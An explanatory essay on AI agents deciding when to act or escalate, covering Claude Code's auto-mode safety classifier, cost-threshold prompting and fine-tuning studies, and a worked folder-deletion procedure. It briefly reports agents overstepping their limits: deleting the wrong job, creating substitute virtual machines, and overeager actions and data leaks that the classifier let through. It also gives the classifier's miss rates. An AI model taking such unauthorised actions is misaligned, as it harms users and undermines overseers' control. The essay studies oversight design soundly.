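By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention over time. At most 7% of the requests, then, changed what the agent did next. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

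Auto mode is an alternative with three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run freely. Edits to files inside the project also run freely, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

The classifier's rules are much more specific than those in the *Model Spec*. More than twenty describe actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Another treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block this, and the same rule would cover GPT-5.6 Sol's substitute virtual machines.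 The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

It works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons carefully, but only about actions the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
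| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second from 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the third from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because the 17% is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The second stage therefore allows more dangerous actions to reduce needless blocks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful the dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 needless blocks and allows about 10 more overeager actions. This is worthwhile if an overeager action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually leads to a single retry. If a retry takes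 ten seconds, that limit is equivalent to losing a little over two hours of work.

Some of the incidents Anthropic lists, such as an attempted change to a production database, could do far more harm than that. Using the first stage alone might be better for such work, but it would soon bring back the interruptions. Auto mode hands control to the user after 20 blocks in a session. If the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, a session would reach that limit after roughly 235 of them, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

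In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A higher estimate of the harm wouldn't correct that error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

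Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, and arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully. Many users are in between and approve requests out of habit, and Anthropic gives no error rate for them.

### Telling a model the costs

A developer can also try to change the model's own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models they tested, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. Both models' implicit thresholds had been well below that. The prompts still stated an accuracy for each case, and a decision counted as correct if the model acted when that accuracy was above 75% and escalated when it was below.

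| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly used the stated costs unless it could reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help it, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either stated costs or reasoning, and improved most with both. Since the prompt supplied the accuracy, the improvement must come from a better threshold or from applying one more consistently, not from either model becoming better at judging its own accuracy. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the problem takes only one multiplication.

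The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples of that multiplication. Each example derives the error rate from the accuracy in the prompt, multiplies it by the cost ratio, and compares the result with 1. At an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. The examples used six ratios from 2 to 50 and covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments. After training, Qwen was right almost 100% of the time, including on film preferences, which the training had left out. The one error the researchers describe occurred when acting and escalating had the same expected cost.

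Without the stated accuracy, the score dropped to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%. If it assumes 80%, it acts at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalates at 8 and above, regardless of the case. That is usually the right choice at extreme ratios, which keeps the overall score high. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the case, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

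This training therefore taught Qwen to apply the right threshold to a number it is given, but did not improve its own probability estimates. A working agent rarely receives such a number, so the developer would have to supply one, for example by recalibrating the agent's confidence scores. A line of ordinary code can then compare the number with the threshold. The fine-tuned model is more useful when the accuracy and the costs are given in free text that code can't easily read.

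### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen3 32B, to notice missing facts. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They trained it on 120 tasks from HiL-Bench, either database queries or programming, and tested it on 30 others of each kind. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a fact deliberately left out of the task and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also gained a score equal to the share of missing facts it had uncovered.

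These rewards set a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, uncovering one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, for a total benefit (B) of 0.55. The penalty for an irrelevant question (H) is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1/0.65, and the model maximizes its reward by asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A developer whose users dislike interruptions could raise the penalty to 0.55, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

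The results below are from Scale AI's own copy of the *HiL Bench* paper. Ask-F1 combines how many gaps the questions uncover with how many of the questions are relevant. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, programming | 4% | 12% | 21% |
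| Solved, database | 11% | – | 24% |
| Solved, programming | 1% | – | 7% |

The test had 30 tasks of each kind, so the improvement in programming is about two more solved tasks. The change in the questions is better established. With only a lower threshold for asking, the model would normally uncover more gaps but also ask more irrelevant questions. Here both measures improved, so the model must also have become better at judging which questions to ask or at wording them.

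*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the trained model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. Nearly half of the gain from training on one kind of task carried over to the other, which supports this conclusion. But the same simulated person answered questions in both and rejected any that were too broad, so a model that had only learned to ask narrower questions would improve on both as well. Every practice task also had gaps in its instructions, so the model never practised proceeding without asking when the instructions were complete.

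Commercial models have also improved at this. GPT-5.5 uncovered 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and the same share of each model's questions was relevant. Trinh and colleagues can't tell from these scores what OpenAI changed.

### A procedure for one deployment

Suppose a team wants an agent to clear old folders from a shared server. The numbers are invented but match the folder example.

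The team first excludes actions that need consent regardless of the odds, such as deleting another team's folders. For the rest, it estimates gains and losses in minutes. Freeing the space saves 10 minutes of work, a wrong deletion wastes 190, and asking the folder's owner takes 2. Deleting beats doing nothing when p, the probability that the folder is safe to delete, exceeds 190/200 = 0.95. It beats asking a reliable owner only when p exceeds 1 − 2/190, or about 0.989.

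Next, the team measures the agent's implicit threshold. It runs the agent on a copy of the server, with the real prompt and tools, and attaches a stated reliability to the evidence about each folder, from 80% up to 99.9%. The agent has to carry out the deletions, because models that ask for permission when judging an action often don't ask when performing it. If the agent switches from asking to deleting at 93%, it is treating a wrong deletion as about 14 times as bad as a question, while the team's estimate is 95 times. At p = 0.95 it would delete, for an expected loss of 9.5 minutes, instead of taking 2 minutes to ask. The team adds its estimates of both losses to the prompt, allows more reasoning and measures again. If the threshold is still too low, the team can use ordinary code to block deletions when p is below 0.989.

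That code needs accurate probabilities, so the team now removes the stated reliabilities and collects the agent's own scores for past folders that somebody has since checked. Suppose the agent scored 300 of these folders at 0.99, but 12 held something people needed. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.96, which is below the 0.989 threshold, so the agent should ask. To be 95% confident that a group of folders is above the threshold, the team would need about 280 of them without a mistake.

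Few teams have that much data, which is another reason to make actions reversible. If the agent moves folders to a Trash folder on another disk, a mistake wastes perhaps 10 minutes instead of 190. The threshold for acting without asking falls to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and 14 folders without a mistake are enough to support it.

The team then tests the agent with matched pairs, running each version several times and counting needless questions as well as wrong deletions:

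| What differs within the pair | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The folder has a recent backup, or it doesn't | Delete more readily when there is a backup |
| The folder belongs to this team, or to another | Never delete the other team's folder without consent |
| An automatic job will delete the folder at midnight, or no job exists | Reach the same outcome for the folder in both versions |
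| The request says "tidy up", or it says "clear out" | Behave the same way, if the team means the same thing by both |

A new model needs the same measurements, even if it comes from the same company. Once the agent is in use, somebody should look through a random sample of the Trash before it empties. Otherwise the team will hear only about the missing folders that people happen to notice.
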